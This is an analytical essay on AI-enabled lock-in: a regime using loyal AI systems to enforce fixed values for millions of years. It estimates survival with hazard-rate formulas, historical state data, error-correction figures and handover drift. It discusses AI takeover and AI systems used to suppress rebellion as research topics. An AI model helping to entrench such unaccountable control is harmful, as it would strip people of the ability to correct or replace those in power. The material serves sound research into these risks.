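# What Could End an AI-Enabled Lock-In, and How to Estimate the Rate

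## What an AI-enabled lock-in is and what would count as its end

In writing about the long-term future, a lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of civilisation, such as who governs, what the powerful value, or whether people exist at all. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced AI would let a government, company or alliance deliberately cause a lock-in, and that it could last millions of years or more.

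In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a lock-in might work. Suppose a world government wants one constitution to hold forever. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either lets the system run the country or makes every military and police machine obey the constitution and refer disputes to the system. The government stores copies of the system's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. The AI systems that do the daily work might change as they keep learning, so the government restarts the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to answer its questions.

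A locked-in order is the set of institutions and values that prevail after an AI-enabled lock-in. It might be permanent, or it might last a very long time and then end. Judging which is more likely requires explaining why the order would be stable and defining what would count as its end.

### The argument that lock-in is feasible

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed argument that such a scheme could work. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI advanced enough that someone could build a system to do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume smarter AI, and they allow that developing systems with the right stabilising features might take more time after AGI arrives. Given AGI, they make three claims, about storing values, pursuing them and defending the institution that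 pursues them.

The storage claim is that people could preserve detailed values without losing any information. Oral tradition distorts what it passes on, and writing can record only limited detail. With AGI, a government could store a whole mind, either an emulation of a human brain or a purpose-built AI system, and consult it whenever a new situation arose. The stored goal might be to keep decisions democratic, to ban certain weapons, to honour a particular religion, or to do whatever some group of people would have wanted. Digital error correction, which uses redundant data to repair damaged copies, could keep the record intact for millions or billions of years.

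The claim about faithful pursuit is that AI-based institutions could competently serve the stored values until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves required stopping. Rulers today must delegate to people, who have aims of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise observe that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, while permanent loyalty from AI supporters would be much easier to secure. All this presupposes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it, because human-level systems would be enough, a ruler without rivals could use slow and expensive methods without facing less careful competitors, and the systems' values would only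 need to be close to the founders'. If alignment failed altogether, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

The defence claim concerns a dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic power. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. It could keep copies of everything it needed across the Earth and later on other planets, so only a global event could prevent it from rebuilding. Loyal AI systems would do every essential job, so a general strike would not hurt it, and it could watch potential rivals with few resources. The claim is subject to three outer limits: alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical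 upheaval of the whole universe, which standard cosmology does not predict.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone would reach that position by winning a race. A report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest, imitate and catch up, and the main uncertainty is how fast. In the second, AGI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that could make the leader's economic advantage permanent. The defence claim does not depend on the second view, since the major powers could also create a dominant institution by agreement. MacAskill adds that a single country could lock in its own constitution at home, or that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforce. The argument about uncontested power would not cover these cases, because other countries would remain outside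 the arrangement.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments for storage and defence solid but are less certain about faithful pursuit. Although they know of no credible, specific objection to total stability, they cannot identify and rule out every source of value drift. Value drift is a change in the goals of those in power that someone holding the original goals would not endorse.

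Their confidence also depends on the period. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long while completely stagnant. A government willing to give up growth and new technology would meet few situations that its founders had not foreseen. Over billions of years, the civilisation would have to leave the Earth and might meet aliens. It might also discover unexpected physics, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few centuries. They worry most about aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible. They also make a weaker claim, which they regard as fairly robust, that such a society should be given at least a 20% probability of being feasible. Both judgements rest on argument rather than a measured rate.

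The 20% figure means there is at least a one-in-five chance that somebody could build a society that would then very probably last. The paper calls an institution very stable only if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, where probability means roughly the forecast of an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours. A society with a one-in-five chance of surviving for a trillion years would therefore not count as very stable. Any estimate of how long an order would last has to separate doubt about what is technically possible from chance events within a world where it is possible.

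The paper is about whether lock-in is feasible and says much less about how likely it is. It accepts that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that its own founders could not later change, but it also gives reasons to expect some stabilisation. Some past rulers plainly wanted lasting control, a society made rich by AI could afford to pay for stability, and if every year brings some fixed chance of entering a stable state, a society will enter one eventually. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) describes a similar asymmetry, in which a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, while even a few years under a society in favour of it could settle the matter indefinitely. MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects, partly because rulers could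 use a short hold on power to secure a longer one, which he calls lock-in escape velocity.

These are arguments about how an order would begin. It could be very unlikely to begin and very hard to end, or the reverse.

### Competing definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines lock-in more generally as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

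Finnveden and colleagues object that defining lock-in by impossibility requires deciding whose abilities count. An AI system built to dislike a certain change may have every physical means of making it and still never do so. MacAskill raises much the same difficulty about human rulers, who could revise the society they have shaped but keep choosing not to. He regards these as some of the central cases of lock-in, and a definition based on impossibility leaves them out.

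*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in by probability. A feature is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction qualifies, as would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it made global coordination permanently impossible. The paper is especially concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced subset of the original possibilities and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Several rival states could meet this condition together, provided that all their values fell within the subset. The term covers any case that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is, even one that ends when humanity's descendants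 meet aliens after a billion years. The paper acknowledges as a drawback that this definition groups a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions with the settled views of a society that has reflected for a very long time and remains open to persuasion.

MacAskill considers this the best definition available but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state with no exit, whereas the definition describes a fall in uncertainty, with no sharp threshold for how large the fall must be. Defining lock-in as a state that persists would not help much, because a loose test of persistence would include trivial cases and a strict one would exclude a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. He prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence", which he applies to an effect that meets three conditions: it could easily not have occurred, it should be expected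 to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it should predictably change the expected value of the far future.

The definition by probability is easier to use for estimating the end of a lock-in, because nobody has to settle who could have acted otherwise. MacAskill's version highlights that the effect of an early decision can outlast the arrangement it created.

### Regime, values and influence

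Karnofsky's definition of lock-in mentions "who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant", and either can change without the other. A regime ends when its rulers and institutions lose power. Its values end when no powerful actor still pursues them. The influence of an early choice ends when the expected long-run future is the same as it would have been had the choice gone the other way.

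Suppose that after ten thousand years a fault disables the central AI system of the world government described earlier, and the provinces break away. Each province keeps a stored copy of the constitution, writes the same state religion and weapons ban into its own charter, and trains its own AI systems to enforce them. The regime has fallen, but its values govern every successor, so by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the global value lock-in has not been interrupted.

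History partly supports this pattern. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) summarises research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional cause vanished long ago. It also describes values and institutions as reinforcing each other, so a regime's fall would remove one support for its values even where they survive. Institutions can also outlast the values they imposed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but traditional practice gradually returned after his death, while pharaohs went on ruling Egypt.

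Influence is harder to observe because it requires comparing what happened with a history that did not happen. MacAskill asks whether the United States or China would become the dominant power after the development of superintelligent AI. The system of government might change dramatically in either case, but which country wins could still affect how well the far future goes. He also considers the American founders, whose liberal values have survived in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States built the first superintelligence and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced an order that none of them could have imagined.

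Influence can also last longer than the values, or end before they do. If a locked-in order wrecked the planet and everyone died, the regime and its values would be gone, but the choice that set up the order would have made a permanent difference. Conversely, Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it led might all converge on similar behaviour from very different starting points. An American-led order and a Chinese-led one could then reach the same conclusions without either falling, and it would no longer matter which had won.

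A nullifying event is a later event that either ends the order or erases the difference an earlier choice made. These can happen at different times, so we cannot use the rate of one as the rate of the other. For example, if we know only how often governments collapse, we can infer little about how often their values disappear. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular individual or regime.

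### Permanent and metastable orders

An order is permanent, as the term is used here, if it has a real chance of lasting as long as usable resources do. It is metastable if it can last very long but is almost certain to end given enough time. Which of these it is depends on the size of its yearly risk of ending and how that risk changes over time. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a very low risk of existential catastrophe, if it stays constant, practically guarantees a catastrophe over a long enough period. The same arithmetic applies to the end of a locked-in order. As an illustration, an order with a steady risk of one in a million per year would probably survive its first hundred thousand years, but its chance of surviving ten million would be about 1 in 22,000. An order can still be permanent if its risk is above zero. If usable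 resources lasted a trillion years, an order with a steady risk of one in ten trillion per year would have about a 90% chance of lasting until they ran out.

History is a poor guide to these rates, because technology might remove many of the old causes of change. Karnofsky lists ageing and death, generational turnover, the limits of any government's control, natural events, and governments' wish to improve things. New inventions would also stop disrupting societies at technological maturity, when nearly every important technology has been invented. It is unclear how much stability removing these causes would add, even in the case of death. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would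 gain only four years in power if ageing disappeared.

Four groups of causes remain to be estimated. The first is value drift as AI systems learn and hand over to successors, which could change an order's values even if its institutions stayed the same. The second is renewed competition. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove this cause than the others, since a government in full control at home can still be attacked from abroad. The third is expansion into space, which could put settlements beyond the centre's reach but could also protect an order by spreading copies of it across many star systems. The fourth is natural catastrophes and contact with aliens, either of which could destroy even an order with stable values and no rivals on Earth.

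## Turning the chance of an ending into a rate per year

Suppose that an order has the same small chance, r, of ending in every year that it still stands. It gets through one year with probability 1 − r, and through t years with that number multiplied by itself t times. The result is almost exactly

S(t) = exp(−rt)

where S(t) is the chance that the order still exists after t years. Statisticians call r the hazard. For a locked-in order it is the nullification rate, meaning the chance per year of a nullifying event, given that none has happened yet.

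If an order has a constant rate r of ending per year, its average lifetime is 1/r years, and its chance of survival falls to 50% after about 0.69/r years. An order with an even chance of lasting a million years has a rate of about 7 in 10 million per year, and one with an even chance of lasting a billion years has a rate of about 7 in 10 billion. Anyone who thinks an order would probably last a billion years must therefore also think that its yearly risk, averaged over that time, is below 7 in 10 billion.

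The formula also turns a forecast for a fixed period into a yearly rate. A 10% chance of falling within a century corresponds to a constant rate of about 1 in 950 per year. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney converts the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will not survive the next century to a rate of about 0.0069 per year.

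Nobody could measure the lower rates by observing how long one order lasts. An order with a rate of 7 in 10 million per year would have a better than 99% chance of surviving 5,000 years, roughly the span of written history, and so would an order with a rate a thousand times lower. Observers who saw an order last that long would have almost no evidence about which of the two rates applied.

### Tarsney's nullifying events

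Tarsney's paper concerns longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. He considers attempts to put the world into some state S when it would otherwise have been in not-S. Such an attempt matters in the long run only if both states would persist. The benefit disappears if the world soon leaves S, and if the world would soon have entered S anyway, the attempt only makes the change happen earlier.

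He models both possibilities as exogenous nullifying events. A negative event puts the world into not-S, and a positive event puts it into S. In his example, S means that the part of the universe reachable from Earth contains an intelligent civilisation. A self-destructive war would be a negative event. If humanity had already died out, the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth would be a positive one. After the first event of either kind, the state of the world no longer depends on whether the original attempt succeeded. "Exogenous" means only that the chance of these events does not depend on which action someone chooses now, so a civilisation can still cause them itself.

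In this model, r is the combined rate of positive and negative events, and exp(−rt) is the chance that neither has happened by year t. The formula describes how long a difference lasts, which may be much less time than the state itself lasts. Suppose a locked-in religion has a 1 in a million chance per year of losing power, and that if its founders had failed, some other group would have had a 4 in a million chance per year of establishing the same religion. The combined rate is 5 in a million per year, so the difference the founders made has an even chance of lasting about 140,000 years, compared with about 690,000 years for the religion itself.

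To find out how low r must be for long-run effects to dominate, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One grant pays for public health programmes in poor countries and yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health. The other pays for work to reduce existential risk. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour for a thousand years to surviving that period, its chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the second grant raises the chance by p = 2 in 100 trillion. He calls this a very conservative lower bound.

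The benefit then depends on how much is at stake in each future year. In the steady-state model humanity never leaves the solar system, and civilisation produces a constant value v per year:

Expected benefit = p × ∫ v exp(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the years from the start of the far future, which he places a thousand years from now, until the Earth may become uninhabitable 500 million years later. With v at 6 billion QALYs per year, the grant is worth about 0.00012 QALYs for each year that its effect lasts. To match the health grant's 10,000 QALYs, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. The critical rate in the steady-state model is therefore about 0.000000012 per year, or 1.2 in 100 million.

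In the cubic-growth model people settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the stakes grow too:

Expected benefit = p × ∫ [v + w n(t)] exp(−rt) dt

Here n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t, and w is the value each star adds per year, which Tarsney sets at 300 million people living happy lives. The critical rate is now about 0.000135 per year, which corresponds to an average duration of 7,400 years. The benefit depends heavily on r. When r falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the existential-risk grant goes from being about 3 times as valuable as the health grant to about 33,000 times as valuable.

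Both thresholds are break-even points in a comparison of two grants, not estimates of how long anything will last. They depend on the other assumptions. If $1 million could reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as the Earth does today, the steady-state threshold would be half a million times higher, at 0.006 per year. An effect can pass the test without being at all permanent. At the cubic threshold of 0.000135 per year, its chance of lasting a million years is effectively zero.

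Tarsney does not estimate r. For the survival of civilisation, he is reasonably confident that r is below 1 in 100 per year, and he sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 1 in 100 billion billion. He suspects r is much higher for reforms to institutions or values, which later generations can more easily undo, or make themselves if the first attempt fails. In effect, the argument for AI-enabled lock-in is that AI would remove this difference by making institutions as hard to reverse as extinction.

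### Rates that fall as an order secures itself

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he doubts that risks will decline. He points out that the existential risks that worry us most today were largely unimaginable a hundred years ago, and new abilities could keep creating new dangers. Many people think instead that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period.

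A locked-in order, however, would work to lower its own rate. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill illustrates lock-in escape velocity with the leaders of a world government who can very probably keep power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, use the 20 to secure a further 40, and so on. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process and give three reasons why it would be easier than securing everything at once. The rulers could spread the cost over time, learn how to build more stable AI systems along the way, and postpone deciding exactly what to lock in.

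MacAskill gives no failure rate for each step, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that every period, whether it lasts 10 years or 10,000, carries a 2% chance of failure. The order passes a million years after seventeen periods, and its chance of surviving that long is 0.98^17, or about 71%. The yearly failure rate falls from about 1 in 500 in the first decade to about 3 in 100 million in the seventeenth period. The chance of survival still tends to zero as the periods continue, because each one carries the same 2% chance of failure.

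Now suppose the chance of failure halves each time, to 1%, then 0.5%, and so on. These chances never add up to more than 4%, so the order has about a 96% chance of surviving forever.

The general rule replaces rt in the formula with the summed hazard H(t), which is the total of the yearly rates from the start to year t:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

An order has some chance of lasting forever only if H(t) stays below a finite limit. A limit of 0.04 gives the 96% chance just described, a limit of 0.69 gives 50%, and a limit of 3 gives 5%. The yearly rate has to fall fast enough to keep H(t) below such a limit. Approaching zero is not enough, because the rate also does that in the 2% case, where H(t) has no limit.

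| Illustration | 1 million years | 1 billion years | 1 trillion years | 100 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 in a million per year | 37% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 2% in every period | 71% | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| 2%, then halving each period | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| The same halving risk, plus a fixed 1 in a billion per year | 96% | 35% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

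The last column corresponds roughly to when Tarsney expects the last stars to burn out. An order with a 2% risk in every period has about a 41% chance of lasting until then, so it would count as permanent even though it would eventually fail if time were unlimited. In practice, the chance of permanence depends on the hazard summed up to the point when resources run out.

The bottom row is less favorable to would-be rulers who want permanence, because getting better at staying in power is not enough if one cause of failure keeps a fixed rate, however small. That cause will eventually become the main risk, so they would have to keep reducing every risk, including those from outside.

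It is also hard to see how rulers could know that their risk was only 2% per period. Under MacAskill's schedule, each new period is about as long as the order's entire history so far. If the rulers had only that history to go on, and had begun by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, they should give the order an even chance of surviving the next period. Its chance of surviving seventeen periods would then be about 1 in 130,000. To justify a 98% chance of surviving each period, they would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how their AI systems work or tests that simulate conditions they have not yet met. Some faults might also take centuries to appear, so decades of success would not reveal them.

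### Averaging over uncertain rates

The calculations so far treat the rate as known, but nobody knows it. Averaging the plausible rates and putting the result into the formula gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

Suppose someone thinks an order's rate of ending is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 per year or 1 in 100 million per year. The order has practically no chance of lasting a million years at the higher rate and about a 99% chance at the lower one, so its overall chance is about 49.5%. Averaging the two rates instead gives about 1 in 20,000 per year, which matches neither possibility. An order with that rate would have less than one chance in a billion billion of lasting a million years.

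The overall rate also declines over time, starting at 1 in 20,000. If the order is still standing after 100,000 years, it is almost certainly the stable kind, because a fragile order would very probably have fallen by then. The expected rate for the following year is then about 1 in 70 million. Tarsney notes in a footnote that uncertainty about a fixed rate makes it behave like a declining one. Unlike the decline in MacAskill's scenario, this one happens because observers learn which kind of order it is, not because the order becomes safer.

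Averaging in this way also keeps doubt about whether a lasting order is feasible separate from the risk of chance events. Suppose there is a 20% probability that an order has only a 1 in a trillion chance of ending each year, and that otherwise it would collapse quickly. Its chance of surviving either a million or a billion years is about 20%, because an order that wasn't feasible would have collapsed long before then.

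Over very long periods, the answer depends mostly on the probability someone gives to the lowest rates, and very little on their best guess of the rate. Tarsney relies on this when he returns to the two grants. He argues that it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 1,000 probability to large-scale space settlement, or, given settlement, less than 1 in 1,000 to a rate of one in a million per year or lower. These two probabilities are enough to make the existential-risk grant about 47 times as valuable as the health grant. He is uneasy about this result because it rests on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

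The average lifetime of an order has the same weakness. If the annual chance of ending is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, the average lifetime is about 50 million years, but the order has an even chance of ending within about 72,000 years. The chance of surviving to a stated date is less misleading, because a possibility with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can add at most 0.1 percentage points to it.

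### How long past states lasted

One way to choose a starting rate is to use historical data. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applies survival analysis, normally used to study deaths in living things or failures in machines, to premodern states. For each age, this method estimates the risk of ending among states that have reached that age, which is the hazard as defined here.

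The team built a database called MOROS. According to the website Resilience, it covers 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and the team also used Seshat, a historical database with records of 291 polities. They counted an organisation as a state if it enforced rules over a given territory and population. They left out modern states because a state's full lifespan can't be measured until it has ended.

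*The vulnerability of aging states* finds that a state's risk of ending rises over roughly its first 200 years and then levels off, so the hazard is not constant, as it would be if age made no difference. Some states last for millennia. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, and very few people live past a hundred.

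The curve does not directly support the idea of escape velocity. If an order were steadily securing itself, its hazard would fall. These states' hazard instead rose for two centuries and then stayed roughly constant, so they were metastable at best.

Even the levelling off may come partly from mixing different kinds of state. Suppose every state over 200 years old had a 1 in 200 chance of ending each year. Only about 1 in 22,000 of them would last another 2,000 years, and a sample of 324 would probably contain none. The states that lasted for millennia may have been sturdier from the beginning. As fragile states drop out of a sample, the average risk among the rest falls, as it did for the observer with two possible rates. The average could therefore stay level while the risk to individual states was still rising.

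The historical rate of endings in MOROS is an imperfect guide to how long a lock-in of values would last. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, MOROS classifies each ending as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a dynastic shift. A new dynasty might rule by the same laws and worship the same gods, so counting every ending makes the rate too high for estimating the persistence of values. The data also miss some changes in values, which makes the rate too low. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that some societies came through crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Such a society counts as a survivor even if its founders would have hated what it became.

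### Whether removing old causes removes the old rate

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why past governments were unstable and explain why each might matter less in a world with advanced AI.

- Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would have no foreign rivals.
- Ageing and death bring new leaders and new generations with different views. AI systems would not have to die, and medicine might stop people from ageing.
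- New technology can favour new values. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. This would stop at technological maturity, or earlier if one coalition were so strong that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.
- Internal rebellion succeeds when soldiers and officials join it or stand aside, or when rebels are strong enough to win without them. Loyal AI systems would close the first route, and an overwhelming difference in power would close the second.

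They offer the list to show that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, and they say that the four causes may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The list supports that modest claim well, but a rate near zero would need much more support.

Of these causes, ageing and death have the best evidence for how much they contribute. Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, based his four-year estimate on a statistical model of political leaders' careers that separates the effect of age on their risk of losing power from other influences. Dictators ruled for about 12 years on average. If their yearly risk of losing power were constant, a rise from 12 years to 16 would mean that removing ageing had cut that risk by a quarter. Most dictators lose power for other reasons, often because the people around them push them out.

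Even when dictators die in office, their regimes usually survive. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* summarises a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign interventions. The comparison exaggerates how little a dictator's death threatens the regime, because a dictator who keeps power until he dies probably leads an unusually secure regime, and one year is a short time in which to look for change. A regime can also survive its leader's death but adopt different aims, so Caplan could still be right about succession in the Soviet Union and China.

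Sandberg's four years might also be too low for the future. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. One explanation he examines is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal. If so, more of them will stay in office until old age ends their rule, and abolishing ageing would add more years than it would have in the past. More generally, the benefit of removing one cause of failure depends on how many others remain.

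Other evidence suggests that removing rivals helps regimes last much longer. *Political science meets physical science* cites the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who find that autocracies born in revolution last a very long time. They attribute this to united elites and the destruction of every rival elite. An AI-run government could go further in both respects. But long-established democracies have also been stable without destroying their rivals, so there may be several ways to reach a low yearly chance of ending, and researchers do not know which would still work over a million years.

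The main difficulty is the size of the required reduction. With 1 in 200 per year again as an illustrative historical rate, an even chance of lasting a million years requires a rate about 7,200 times lower, so the changes that AI brings would have to remove about 99.986% of the old risk. If they removed 99%, the order would have an even chance of lasting only about 14,000 years.

No historical record is detailed enough to support a figure like 99.986%. Even if historians could trace each of the 324 endings in MOROS to one of the four causes, by a standard statistical rule other causes could plausibly account for up to about 0.9% of endings. At the illustrative rate, that is a risk of up to about 1 in 22,000 per year, and an order with a risk that high would have an even chance of lasting about 15,000 years. The true risk from other causes could be zero, but the case for a much lower rate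 has to rest on how an AI-run order would work, because data on past states can't establish it.

Scheffer and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. They argue that a state's resilience matters as much as the easily spotted immediate causes of its fall, such as conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts. Their co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist, says outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Protecting a fragile state from invasion may only mean that a drought or a coup ends it later. Three of the four causes in *AGI and Lock-in* could work partly as such triggers. Scheffer also warns that modern societies are not immune to the old mechanisms, and says perceived unfairness and scarcity could still drive discontent. Loyal AI police might make discontent harmless to the rulers, but they would not stop the rulers' own decisions from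 slowly getting worse.

An AI-run order might also face causes of failure that no ancient state had, such as common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes many copies or safeguards fail together. A kingdom's thousands of officials were unlikely to all share one flaw. Historical rates per year also may not apply to an AI-run order. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems could think much faster than people, and that wars and shifts of power might speed up in proportion. If a year came to hold a hundred times as many decisions and conflicts, a historical risk of 1 in 200 per year could become about 1 in 2, unless the order prevented it.

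Applying the historical rate unchanged would still be a mistake. Every state in the data relied on mortal people who could defect, and almost all had neighbours who could invade. A world government staffed by loyal AI systems would lack these weaknesses, which ended many of those states. It is more reasonable to treat the historical rate as one of several possible rates and average the survival chances they imply, weighted by the probability of each rate. For example, someone might give a 30% probability to a rate of 1 in 200 per year, because the argument for stability could contain a mistake, and 70% to a rate of 1 in 10 million. The government would then have about a 63% chance of lasting a million years. Reducing the lower rate further could not raise that chance above 70%.

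## Estimating drift when AI systems replace one another

A world government staffed by AI systems could lose its founders' values without losing a war or facing a revolt, if the systems came to pursue something else. This could happen in four ways. Hardware faults could corrupt the stored record of the values. The systems that act on the record could change their goals as they learned, even if the record survived. Advances in science could make the concepts the founders used to state their goals meaningless. Finally, engineers replacing an old AI system might fail to give its successor the same goals.

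Engineers can calculate the risk from hardware faults fairly well. No comparable data exists for the other three sources, which probably contribute far more to the total risk.

### Copying errors

The simplest protection against hardware faults is to store every bit several times and use the majority value. If the copies are damaged independently, the chance that most of them are altered falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Error-correcting codes achieve the same protection with less storage by adding check digits, calculated from the message, that let a computer work out which bits have flipped. For a long enough message, such a code can make the chance of an error arbitrarily small while lengthening the message by only a constant factor.

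Faults can also build up during a long calculation. Finnveden and colleagues cite a remedy that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1956. The computer splits the calculation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common output. A calculation that would take w steps without this remedy then takes a number of steps proportional to w log w. If w grows from a trillion to a million trillion, the number of steps needed for each original step rises by only half.

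On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data free of errors for a billion years, with less than a 1% chance of failure. Lukas Finnveden replied with a rough estimate, using an error rate for ordinary computer memory from a programming website, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. He assumed that the computer resets each bit once a day to the value held by most of its copies.

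| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About a million errors somewhere in the petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Earthquakes or careless staff could still destroy a whole site, so Finnveden added five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, which would be restored within a day. There would then be a 99.96% chance that at least one site held the data at all times for a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The two chances of failure add up to about 0.05% over a billion years, or roughly 1 in 2 trillion per year.

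The estimate assumes a working civilisation that keeps replacing the hardware, because an untouched archive would decay however many copies it held. It also assumes that the sites fail independently. If there were a 1 in a billion chance per year of a failure that corrupted every copy at once, such as a faulty software update, the chance of keeping the data for a billion years would drop from 99.95% to about 37%, and extra copies would not help.

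Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on redundancy would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden answered that such a civilisation would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

### Learning and changing concepts

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs its programs correctly. But a system that learns can change its goals without any storage or computing error. Every copy of the new state would match, so the error checks would find nothing wrong.

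How much this matters depends on how the system stores its goals. If they were in a separate file that learning never altered, such as a formula for scoring outcomes, protecting that file would protect the goals. Human values, by contrast, seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experience can alter. Finnveden and colleagues think it is hard to be confident that AGI would be different, although they also think it plausible that drift would be very rare.

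People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new information. Evolution probably favoured this flexibility because it helped our ancestors to reproduce. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals might be able to leave much of this flexibility out of the system. But they could not shield it from new information, which it needs to do its job.

New information is particularly difficult to handle when it changes the concepts in which an agent's goals are stated. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are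 not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the model.

De Blanc illustrates a possible solution with an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's program searches for the mapping between the two models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible, then uses it to translate the goal into the new model. In the best of ten runs, the translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is the sensible answer.

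Other goals would carry over less cleanly. The same mapping matches the middle of the new corridor about equally to the second and third positions of the old one. An agent that had wanted to stand in the second position would therefore give the middle about half the value it had given that position, although its makers never specified any partial value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones.

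A government whose constitution protects "persons" might face the same problem once it had to deal with merged or copied minds. Two loyal AI systems could extend the same perfectly preserved text differently, with no further fact about the founders' wishes to settle the matter. It is unclear whether we should count either reading as drift. But if one of them removed most of what the founders cared about, the founders' values would have ended whether or not we called it drift.

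### The arithmetic of handovers

A handover happens when a successor takes over an AI system's role. If each one has an independent chance q of losing the original values, the earlier survival formula applies, with n handovers in place of t years:

S = (1 − q)^n ≈ exp(−qn)

If one AI system replaces another once a decade, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of drift each time, the yearly rate of drift is 1 in 100,000. Over a million years there would be 100,000 handovers, and the values would have about a 0.005% chance of surviving them all. For an even chance of lasting that long, the chance of drift at each handover (q) would have to be about 7 in a million.

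To be 95% confident from testing alone that q was so low, engineers would need about 430,000 realistic trial handovers without failure. AI systems might run that many in simulation, but a simulation could leave out whatever makes a real handover go wrong.

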